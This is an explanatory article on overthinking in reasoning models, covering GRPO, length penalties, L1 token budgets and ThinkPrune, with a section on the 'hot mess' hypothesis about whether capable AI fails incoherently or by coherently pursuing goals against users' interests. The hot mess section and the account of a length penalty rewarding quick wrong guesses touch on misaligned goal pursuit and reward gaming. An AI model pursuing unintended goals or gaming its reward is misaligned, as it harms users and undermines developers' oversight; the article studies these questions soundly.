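# Training reasoning models not to overthink, and what success at it shows

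## What overthinking is, and what its removal could show

In research on large language models, overthinking is reasoning that continues after the model could already have given the correct answer. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, tend to overthink. A chain of thought is text containing intermediate steps, false starts and checks, and the text of one chain, from the question to the final answer, is called a trace. Long traces cost money because every token (a word or a piece of a word) takes computation to produce. On some tasks, models also answer less accurately when their traces are longer.

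In December 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues named the problem "overthinking" in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached the answer, 5, within 39 tokens. It then solved the sum twelve more times, using methods such as counting objects, subtracting, and converting the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and stopped after 901 tokens.

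The waste turned out to be easy to cut. Chen and colleagues trained the same model on trimmed versions of its own answers, and its output on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, shrank by 48.6% while accuracy held. Length penalties, token budgets and rules for stopping early have since cut much of the excess too. It is less clear what this ease shows. Overthinking might be a quirk of how developers currently train these models, or an early case of something that gets worse as models become more capable.

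### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models widely known in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) calls reasoning models a standard part of modern releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, have five or six settings for how much to reason.

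*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. Training starts from a base model, which has so far learned mainly to continue text. The developers give it questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks with test cases. The model writes a trace for each question, and the program scores the final answer. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward. DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper tags. Neither reward depended on whether each step was useful or on how long the reasoning ran, although DeepSeek capped the length at 32,768 tokens and later doubled the cap.

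To turn these rewards into learning, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The method samples several answers to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and scores each one against the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. If all 16 answers are right, every advantage is zero, and the question gives the model no push.

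Every token in a trace receives the same advantage. If a successful trace reaches the answer in 200 tokens and uses another 600 to recheck it, all 800 tokens receive +1.73. This matters for overthinking because the calculation doesn't distinguish the steps that found the answer from the steps that came after.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average response grew steadily longer. It also began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had explicitly taught it to. Because its skill and the length of its reasoning traces increased in the same run, it is hard to tell whether either caused the other.

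### Wasted tokens and lost answers

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) sorts overthinking by its result. In verbose overthinking, the model wastes tokens but keeps the correct answer, as with 2 plus 3. In harmful overthinking, it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. One model was asked what would decrease in a food web if the gulls disappeared. It first gave the correct answer, krill, then switched to herring, even though by its own explanation herring would increase.

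To find where the correct answer was available in each trace, the researchers cut the trace after every step, appended a sentence that forces an immediate answer, and checked the result. This procedure also counts lucky guesses as correct answers, and a long trace offers many chances for one. Luck is probably not the main explanation, though, because harmful overthinking was about twice as common on free-form questions (a rate of 0.24) as on multiple-choice questions (0.11), where guessing is easier.

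Underthinking, the opposite fault, is stopping before the model has done the reasoning that a correct answer needs. Any method that shortens traces risks causing it.

Inverse scaling in test-time compute means that accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer on the same task. The comparison is between attempts of different lengths, so the term also covers cases in which the model never had the right answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks that produce the effect, and they suggest that current training may encourage it. Accuracy often rises with length at first, then peaks and declines, as Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*.

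### The hot mess hypothesis

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) connect long reasoning to the question of how very capable AI systems will fail. Such systems might consistently pursue a goal their developers never intended, or they might fail erratically, as people often do, with actions that serve no goal. The hot mess hypothesis is that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, so their failures look like accidents rather than pursuit of a wrong goal. One member of the team proposed it in 2023, based on a survey in which one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked more intelligent also tended to be ranked less coherent.

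AI models offer a firmer measure, error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. Error is the squared bias plus the variance, and error-incoherence is the variance divided by that total. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question thirty times and picks the same wrong option every time, its error-incoherence is 0. If its mistakes scatter without favouring any wrong option, the figure approaches 1.

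Because the measure is a share of the error, it doesn't show how large the error is. A critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of that model's error is incoherent by this definition, though the error is very small. The post argues that this gives no reassurance that the model wouldn't coherently pursue goals contrary to its users' interests.

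Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned, even across attempts at the same question. They also give a reason to expect the problem to persist. A language model produces text one step at a time, small deviations add up unless something corrects them, and people will give more capable models longer tasks. On that reading, overthinking, such as rechecking a trivial sum a dozen times, is a minor example of a general trend.

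### The argument from easy removal

The success of the shortening methods invites a reply to the hot mess hypothesis. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Cheap changes to training remove overthinking.
2. Whatever a cheap change to training removes is a training artifact, meaning a behaviour that a particular choice in training produces and that goes away when developers change that choice.
3. So overthinking is a training artifact.
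4. A training artifact is no evidence about what capability itself does to a model's consistency.
5. So overthinking is no evidence that growing capability makes models less consistent.

The opening premise has good support on wasted tokens. Some of the waste can be removed without training. Anthropic advised users who found its model Claude Opus 4.6 overthinking a task to lower the effort setting from high to medium.

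Some overthinking also looks like a training artifact. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traced part of the growth in length to the original GRPO formula, which divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length. Each token of a long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker push downwards than each token of a short wrong answer, so training favours long answers among the wrong ones. Removing the division removes that pressure. If all overthinking had causes like this, the argument would be hard to reject.

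The problem is an assumption in premises 2 and 4. A behaviour can be easy to remove and still return in every new model trained the same way. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) contains a proof meant to show that overthinking is like this. It treats reasoning as a series of moves in which the model can advance towards the solution, idle (for example, by reformulating or checking again) or stop. An outcome reward depends only on whether the model has advanced far enough, so idle moves carry no penalty. The paper concludes that overthinking results from the form of the reward, regardless of the algorithm, base model or data. The theorem concerns an idealised reasoner, but overthinking is also widespread in practice. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models produced between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

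The habit also passes from one model to another without any reinforcement learning. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), fine-tuning another model on just 50 responses from DeepSeek-R1 made its answers much longer. Because developers reproduce this flaw by default and have to remove it each time, we can learn more about future models from it than from a slip in one company's code. Removal can also be shallow. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) links some rechecking to a clash between the answer a model has worked out and its initial guess. That guess still influenced the reasoning after shortening methods had reduced its average length.

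Even if training causes overthinking, overthinking may still be linked to capability, because training also produces the capability. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tracked a GRPO run on a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on AIME problems rose during the run, and so did the number of words about checking and verifying, both before and after the correct answer first appeared in the trace. Among answers to the same question, successful ones repeated their result more often than unsuccessful ones, so rewarding success could also reinforce the repetition.

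Some of that checking may even be useful. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that self-reflection seldom changes the final answer when a model is in use, but that including it in the training data makes the model's first attempt more accurate. However, *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that traces grew during training even on questions the model answered correctly every time at the start, where there was no accuracy left to gain. Wei and colleagues changed the training signal to favour stopping soon after the answer, which shortened the reasoning without reducing performance. So excess length can be separated from skill at least to some degree, though the ease of a fix doesn't show how far.

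Shorter reasoning can also come with more harmful overthinking. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped models as soon as their interim answer had stayed the same for two consecutive steps, average length fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, while the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. But a model trained to choose whether to reason at all wrote less than half as much as a model trained to think more, and its rate of harmful overthinking was somewhat lower, at 8.6% against 11.1%.

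The hot mess hypothesis is about the make-up of errors, so shorter traces count against it only if the remaining errors are also more consistent. They may not be if a model writes more on a question because it is unsure of the answer. Shortening the trace would then reduce neither the uncertainty nor the scatter in its answers.

### Four tests

How much of the argument survives depends on the evidence on four points.

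1. Does changing the training signal change the behaviour? The cleanest evidence comes from runs that keep the base model and the questions fixed and alter only the reward or the formula. A rule that cuts the model off during use can save as many tokens, but it leaves the trained model as it was and so reveals little about the cause.
2. Does the behaviour go away without loss, on unfamiliar tasks too? A model that has learned to be brief on school mathematics may have learned to give up early on everything else. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6's habit of revisiting its reasoning gives better results on harder problems and adds cost on simpler ones, so a test on simple problems alone would miss the price of removing it.
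3. Which of the failures does the method remove? Wasted tokens, correct answers lost along the way, accuracy that falls with length and inconsistent errors each need their own measurement. A lower token count is evidence about waste and, taken alone, about nothing else.
4. How does the behaviour vary with capability when training is held fixed? A new, large model usually differs from an old, small one in its training recipe as well as in its ability, so a plain comparison between them can't separate the two. Models of several sizes from one family, trained alike, come closer. If overthinking grows with size under a fixed recipe, then calling it a training artifact does not remove the worry about capability. If it shrinks, the hot mess hypothesis loses one of its examples, whatever caused the overthinking in the first place.

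## Penalising length during reinforcement learning

An outcome reward gives the same score to a correct answer of 5,000 tokens as to one of 500. The most direct remedy is a length penalty, a term in the training reward that falls as the trace gets longer. By March 2025 there were enough length penalties that a survey, *Stop Overthinking* (2025), treated them as a family of methods. Most of them simply favour shorter answers, but L1 trains a model to keep to a token budget given in the prompt.

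### A reward for short correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, worked with two small open reasoning models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made both by training Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Arora and Zanette gave them this reward:

reward for a correct answer = 1 − α × σ((length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of length)

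reward for a wrong answer = 0

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from only the correct answers to the same question. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and α, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, one a standard deviation longer scores about 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.95. A correct answer of any length scores at least 0.8, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. Because the formula compares answers to the same question, it doesn't penalise answers to hard questions for being longer than answers to easy ones.

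Training took only 100 reinforcement-learning steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, or about 20 hours on four or eight GPUs. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy and average token count on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 and AIME 2024.

| Penalty strength | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
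| α = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

At α = 0.1 the model used 30% fewer tokens on MATH500 and lost 1.2 points of accuracy. More than half of that saving also appeared at α = 0, where the reward had no length penalty. Arora and Zanette suggest this may be because these models had not been through reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy. The penalty's own effect is the difference between α = 0 and α = 0.1, which is a further 15% of the tokens saved and 0.6 points of accuracy lost.

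Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. At α = 0.4, GSM8K answers shrank by 93% and accuracy fell by ten points. AIME has only 30 questions, so its figures are too noisy to rank the settings. A November 2025 revision of the paper averages three training runs per setting and finds that the 7B model can halve its token use with an accuracy loss below 5%.

The 1.5B model gives the best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve accuracy without making answers much longer. Without a length penalty, training raised its GSM8K accuracy from 76.3% to 85.8% but nearly doubled the length of its answers, from 676 tokens to 1,283. With a mild penalty (α = 0.05), it reached 85.2% using only 774 tokens, keeping nearly all of the accuracy gain while avoiding most of the added length. With α = 0.2, accuracy was 79.5%, which is better than before training but about six points worse than with no penalty.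 Comparing the model only before and after training would have hidden that loss.

Arora and Zanette also prove that in an idealised setting the penalty does not reduce accuracy. They assume that the model can learn any distribution over possible answers, and that these include at least one correct answer to every question. Moving probability from a wrong answer, which gets a reward of 0, to a correct one, which gets at least 1 − α, then always raises the expected reward. The model with the highest expected reward therefore gets every question right, with the shortest correct answer.

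Real models don't meet these assumptions. A small model may be right less often when it writes less, and the reward can then favour brevity over accuracy. With α = 0.4, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 0.89, while one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. For a given average length, then, short answers earn more on average as long as they are right more than 79% as often as long ones. With α = 0.1 the threshold is 95%, so a much smaller loss of accuracy is enough to cancel the advantage of short answers.

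### The Kimi k1.5 length reward

The Chinese company Moonshot AI had described a related reward for its model Kimi k1.5 in January 2025. It scores each answer by its position between the shortest and the longest answers in the group:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

The shortest answer scores +0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct answer has this score, multiplied by a weight, added to its reward. A wrong answer gets it only if the score is negative, so short wrong answers earn no bonus. Arora and Zanette's reward ignores the length of wrong answers.

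Both designs measure length relative to the spread within the group. This is a weakness because the pressure to shorten answers doesn't ease as the answers lose unnecessary text. If a group's answers run from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the Kimi reward separates the extremes by a full point, just as it would if they ran from 1,000 to 5,000. When a group has only two correct answers, Arora and Zanette's formula also gives the same rewards in both cases.

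### Why easy questions get the strongest push

GRPO can make this worse because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus its length in tokens divided by 20,000, and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer then earns 0.95 if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.75 if it has 5,000. Group A, from a hard question, has one correct answer of each length and two wrong answers. Group B, from an easy question, has four correct answers, two of each length.

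| | Group A (hard) | Group B (easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Advantage, correct with 1,000 tokens | +1.22 | +1.00 |
| Advantage, correct with 5,000 tokens | +0.75 | −1.00 |
| Advantage, wrong | −0.99 | none in group |
| Gap between the two lengths | 0.46 | 2.00 |

The short and long correct answers differ in reward by 0.20 in both groups. In group A, the wrong answers raise the standard deviation, and dividing by it turns that difference into 0.46. In group B, only length varies, so the standard deviation is small and the difference becomes 2.00. Training therefore pushes down the probability of the correct 5,000-token answer in group B about as strongly as that of a wrong answer in group A.

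Reducing the penalty doesn't help with group B. If the divisor is 40,000 instead of 20,000, the rewards lie half as far apart, but the standard deviation also halves, so the advantages stay at +1 and −1. In group A the gap shrinks to 0.22. Arora and Zanette derive a more general version of the group B result. When every answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer has an advantage of √3, whatever α is. They therefore subtract the average reward of the other answers but don't divide by the standard deviation. When they tried dividing by it, response length and accuracy both fell sharply.

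Some extra pressure on easy questions is sensible, since a model can usually spare more tokens there, but developers can no longer set how strong that pressure is. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this account. They applied GRPO with a plain length penalty to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. On GSM8K, its answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On the much harder AIME 2025, its answers kept most of their length, going from 8,301 tokens to 6,437, and its accuracy fell by fewer points, from 31.1% to 27.5%.

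### How accuracy collapses

A length penalty does most harm when a model's solutions contain little unnecessary text. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on short worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. Within 50 steps, the model's GSM8K answers shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy also fell on three other arithmetic tests, including a drop from 97.8% to 83.9% on MultiArith.

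Training raised the model's average reward on GSM8K from 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.15 to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.21, even though the model got worse at arithmetic. Because the penalty also applied to wrong answers, a quick wrong guess lost less reward than a long failed attempt. Xie and colleagues ran this experiment as a comparison for their own method and tested only one penalty strength, so it is weak evidence of how often a well-chosen penalty would have the same effect.

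Larger models have lost accuracy too. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with a within-group penalty like Kimi's. Average accuracy over seven mathematics tests fell from 68.4% to 60.3% for the 4B model and from 68.9% to 64.4% for the 8B model, whereas training without a penalty raised both averages. In this case the losses were mainly on hard questions. The 4B model lost 18 points on AIME 2024 and 1.5 on GSM8K. The penalty may favour short answers most strongly on easy questions, but a model that solves those questions comfortably can shorten its answers without losing accuracy, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview probably solved them less comfortably.

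Wang and colleagues tried three penalty strengths and tracked how the correlation between length and correctness among answers to the same question changed during training. The correlation was negative at first, meaning that shorter answers were right more often, and then rose towards zero. Models trained with stronger penalties lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Wang and colleagues interpret a negative correlation as overthinking and a positive one as underthinking, and conclude that a penalty first removes waste and then pushes the model towards underthinking.

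The correlation is an imperfect guide, though. A trace may run long because the attempt has already gone wrong, and cutting it short wouldn't correct the answer. And if a model padded all its answers equally, the correlation would be zero even though there was plenty to cut. The falling accuracy is better evidence that the penalty had started to remove useful reasoning.

Two papers trace such collapses to penalties that outweigh correctness. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), too strong a penalty can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero, the reward for a wrong answer. Long correct answers then become rarer, and accuracy collapses once the remaining answers are shorter than the model needs. The paper instead adds a bonus for brevity to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, so every correct answer earns much more than any wrong one. *Mitigating Overthinking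 through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes a similar process, in which the penalty dominates once responses pass a certain length and accuracy gradually falls.

### Penalising correct answers only

Several fixes from 2026 keep the length penalty but change what it applies to. The simplest exempts wrong answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* by training Qwen3-1.7B with 11 rewards under otherwise identical conditions.

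If every attempt at a question fails, the question has no effect on training under an outcome reward alone. Adding a length term creates small differences in reward, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two wrong answers of different lengths, the shorter gets an advantage of +1 and the longer −1, however small the penalty's weight. Training then teaches the model to give up sooner on questions it can't yet solve.

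Lee and colleagues tested eight methods that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers, and all eight eventually collapsed. With a weight of just 0.01, MATH500 accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8% after 1,200 steps. The explanation is less certain than the result, because the printed formula for the runs with small weights penalises the shortest wrong answers most. That should have made wrong answers longer, yet these runs also collapsed.

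Restricting the penalty to correct answers helped, but it didn't make training reliable. Lee and colleagues trained the model this way twice, changing only the random seed. One run ended at 84.4% with 59% fewer tokens than the original model, while the other collapsed to 59.6%. This may happen because, when all the answers in a group are correct, as in group B, the division still turns small differences in length into large advantages.

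Their final method therefore adjusts the penalty during training. The weight grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and shrinks by 5% at a time when accuracy has fallen by two points or more over a window of 100 steps. The method also compares each answer's length with a moving average for the model's recent correct answers, instead of the fixed maximum used in the simpler version. On MATH500, it cut the average answer length by 62%, from 5,553 tokens to 2,134, while accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.4%.

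It isn't clear that the adjustable weight caused the results. The method keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the weight cancels out when every answer in a group is correct. It can affect training only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tested only one model size, with very few repeated runs.

### Scoring length separately from correctness

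Peng and colleagues change the advantage itself. They start from another side effect of adding a length penalty to the reward, which is that it weakens the push towards correct answers in general. In group A, the correct answers average 3,000 tokens. The two wrong answers get a reward of 0 and no length penalty, but they still count in the group's average, so the formula in effect compares each correct answer with a length of 1,500 tokens. A correct answer of average length is then penalised for 1,500 excess tokens. The difference between the short and long correct answers stays the same, but their average advantage before any division is 0.425, compared with 0.5 under an outcome reward alone.

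Their method calculates two advantages and subtracts one from the other:

advantage = correctness advantage − β × length advantage

The correctness advantage compares an answer with all the others in the group. The length advantage compares a correct answer only with other correct ones, and is zero for wrong answers. It is also multiplied by the share of the group that is correct, so the pressure to be short is weaker on hard questions. In the worked example, the length advantages of the short and long correct answers differ by 0.46β in group A and 0.62β in group B. The gap is still larger for the easier question, but only by about a third, whereas under GRPO it was more than four times as large. Halving β now halves the pressure in both groups.

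With this method, the 1.5B DeepSeek model averaged 68.5% on four mathematics tests using 4,908 tokens. Reinforcement learning without a length penalty gave 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, and GRPO with a plain penalty gave 64.6% with 4,747. The separated version therefore saved almost as many tokens as the plain penalty without losing accuracy. Training DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview this way cut its token count from 4,522 to 3,095 and lowered its average accuracy from 72.5% to 72.2%.

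Wang and colleagues go further and drop the length term. Their method reinforces the shortest correct answer in each group more strongly. That answer will sometimes be a lucky guess, but the model is never rewarded for a short wrong answer. Qwen3-8B trained this way used modestly fewer tokens than after ordinary GRPO (5,133 versus 5,998), with no loss of accuracy (71.7% versus 70.6%).

### Penalising individual steps

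All of these methods still penalise a trace as a whole. In the earlier example, where the model used 200 tokens to find the answer and 600 to recheck it, the penalty applies to all 800. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to direct the penalty at the 600 tokens of rechecking.

They divide the trace into chunks and, after each one, measure how probable the model considers the correct answer. A chunk that raises this probability has contributed something. The total penalty depends on how far a correct trace exceeds the median length of the correct answers in its group. If the median is 500 tokens, the 800-token trace is 60% too long, and its total penalty is 0.6 times the chosen strength. The method then divides that total among the chunks, giving more to those that contributed less:

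share of the penalty ∝ exp(−gain ÷ τ)

Here the gain is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer, and τ controls how strongly a chunk's share of the penalty depends on its gain. With τ = 1, if one chunk has a gain of 2 and another has a gain of 0, the first receives 12% of the penalty and the second 88%. Useful chunks aren't fully shielded from the penalty on others, because each token is also rewarded or penalised for the chunks that follow it. An early useful step is therefore penalised in part for later repetition.

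With this method, the 1.5B DeepSeek model's reasoning became 64.3% shorter, and its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. For the 7B model, length fell by about half and accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. Li and colleagues compare their method with other ways of shortening reasoning, but not with reinforcement learning on the same problems without a penalty. Such training can raise these models' accuracy by itself, so part of the accuracy gain may not come from the penalties.

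*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* also bases its penalty on segments of the reasoning trace rather than on the trace's total length. It sorts segments into five groups by length and penalises a trace for having more segments than its peers. It sorts them because failed traces differed from successful ones mainly in their number of short segments, which a total token count would not show.

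### How much of the cut is free

Reinforcement learning without a length penalty shortened the answers in every comparison below, so the fairest measure of a penalty is how much further it shortens them. These models could already reason at length when training began, unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose answers started short and grew longer during training.

| Method and model | Original | Reinforcement learning without a penalty | With the method |
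|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1, 7B, MATH500 | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 92.7%, 3,340 | 92.1%, 2,824 |
| Lee and colleagues, adaptive, Qwen3-1.7B, MATH500 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 4,091 | 88.4%, 2,134 |
| Peng and colleagues, separate length term, 1.5B, four tests | 65.0%, 6,612 | 68.1%, 6,061 | 68.5%, 4,908 |
| Wang and colleagues, Kimi-style penalty, Qwen3-8B, seven tests | 68.9%, 9,250 | 70.6%, 5,998 | 64.4%, 3,967 |

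The three gentler methods removed between 15% and 48% of the tokens that remained after ordinary training, and average accuracy changed by less than a point, which could easily be chance. The Kimi-style penalty removed 34% and lowered accuracy by six points. The models and tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods, but the same saving can clearly have little effect on accuracy in one setting and reduce it substantially in another.

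An average can also hide losses on hard questions, though the loss seen with the adaptive method of Lee and colleagues was probably noise. Accuracy on the hardest level of MATH500 fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a difference of about five questions, while it held steady or improved on every easier level. On MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult problems, the same model improved from 76.4% to 78.1%.

Much of the excess length can therefore be removed without measurable loss of accuracy, at least in mathematics, where nearly all of these results come from, and in models of up to 8 billion parameters. One way to avoid cutting too much is to keep the penalty per token small. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* does this by discounting the reward, so that a correct answer receives slightly less the later it arrives. But nobody can yet predict how far a given model's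 reasoning can be shortened before accuracy falls. Developers find out by monitoring accuracy during training, and the two runs by Lee and colleagues that differed only in their random seed show that the same penalty can preserve accuracy in one run and reduce it in another.

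## Giving the model a budget, or a choice whether to think

A length penalty sets the balance between response length and accuracy during training, before anyone knows which questions the model will be asked. Other methods leave part of that decision until the model is in use. L1 takes a token budget from the prompt, so a user can set a different length for each question. AdaptThink and Thinkless train the model to choose whether a question needs long reasoning.

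### A token target in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, worked with the small model DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. To each training problem they added an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, which they drew at random from between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model with GRPO on this reward:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens in either direction subtracts 0.3. A right answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens therefore scores lower than a wrong answer that hits the target exactly.

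Lee and colleagues found that training collapsed when the reward's length term applied to wrong answers. L1 also applies a length term to wrong answers, but the term pushes their length towards the target instead of towards zero, so the model gains nothing by giving up early unless the target is short.

The drawback is that this reward pays for padding. If a problem takes 200 tokens and the target is 3,000, the model has to fill the rest. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained the model for another 120 steps to treat the number as a ceiling, and called the result L1-Max:

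reward = correctness × clip(α × (budget − actual length) + 0.5)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it uses the whole budget, more if it is shorter, and less if it is longer. If α is again 0.0003, the reward reaches 1 at 1,667 tokens under budget and 0 at 1,667 tokens over.

Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of the budget raised accuracy by about the same amount. On AIME 2025, L1-Max scored 11.9% with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 21.5% with a larger one. The starting model scored 27.3% with no budget, and a version trained further with a limit of 4,000 tokens scored 25.4%.

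At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than s1, a method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit or adds the word "Wait" to prolong it. L1-Max also beat an ordinary Qwen model of the same size on four mathematics tests, averaging 46.2% against 41.0%. Both models wrote fewer than 800 tokens per answer, so some of the skill learned with long traces evidently carries over to short ones.

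A model given a tight budget mainly cuts back on checking its work. Words that signal self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. In one example with a 512-token target, the model added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave a wrong answer. With a 3,600-token target, it got the sum right and solved the problem.

On mathematics, the average length of L1's traces was within about 3% of the target, though individual traces varied more. The length error was 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Another 500 training steps nearly halved both errors but slightly reduced accuracy at large budgets.

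The Korean company Naver also used the method to train a larger, commercial reasoning model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both of L1's rewards and budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Many other commercial models offer coarser control through effort settings.

### A lower cap during training

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) caps attempts during training, as DeepSeek did, but at only 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. It adds no length term to the reward, but it discards everything beyond the cap before scoring, so an answer that comes after the cap earns 0.

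Once an answer fits under the cap, shortening it further earns no extra reward. If every attempt at an easy question is correct and fits under the cap, all the advantages are zero. But an ordinary length penalty under GRPO pushes hardest toward shorter answers in these groups.

A low cap can also cut off most attempts at first, which leaves few correct answers to learn from. Hou and colleagues therefore tried lowering the cap in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. After each stage they continued from the version with the shortest answers, as long as its accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth. The table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics tests.

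| Model | Before training | Straight to 2,000 | In stages to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 | 57.4%, 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 63.2%, 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 | 82.7%, 4,824 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

DeepSeek's 1.5B model had not been through reinforcement learning before, so gains from the training itself may have offset any loss from the cap. The other two models had already been through it, and they lost 2.5 and 3.2 points with the staged version. QwQ-32B, which has four times as many parameters as the largest model in the length-penalty experiments, could also shorten its AIME 2024 traces from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but its accuracy fell sharply once the traces were cut past a certain point.

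The cap applies only in training, and the models exceeded it on hard questions. After the staged training, DeepSeek's 1.5B model averaged 1,938 tokens on MATH500 and 5,631 on AIME 2024. Changing one number in the training set-up therefore removed most of the excess tokens without making every answer the same length.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared L1 and ThinkPrune with a within-group penalty like Kimi's, training with each on the same competition problems. These are the results on MATH500 for two of their three models.

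| Training | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89%, 5,497 tokens | 92%, 5,050 |
| L1, budget 512 | 69%, 436 | 68%, 1,231 |
| L1, budget 1,000 | 75%, 752 | 71%, 1,292 |
| L1, budget 3,000 | 87%, 2,474 | 67%, 1,422 |
| ThinkPrune | 93%, 1,061 | 93%, 3,410 |
| Within-group penalty | 90%, 893 | 90%, 1,467 |

On Qwen3-4B, the within-group penalty scored 15 points higher than L1 with a 1,000-token budget and used only 141 more tokens. One likely reason is that this version of L1 aims for the same length on every question, whereas the penalty lets the model use fewer tokens on easy questions and more on hard ones. The comparison did not include L1-Max, which treats the budget as a ceiling.

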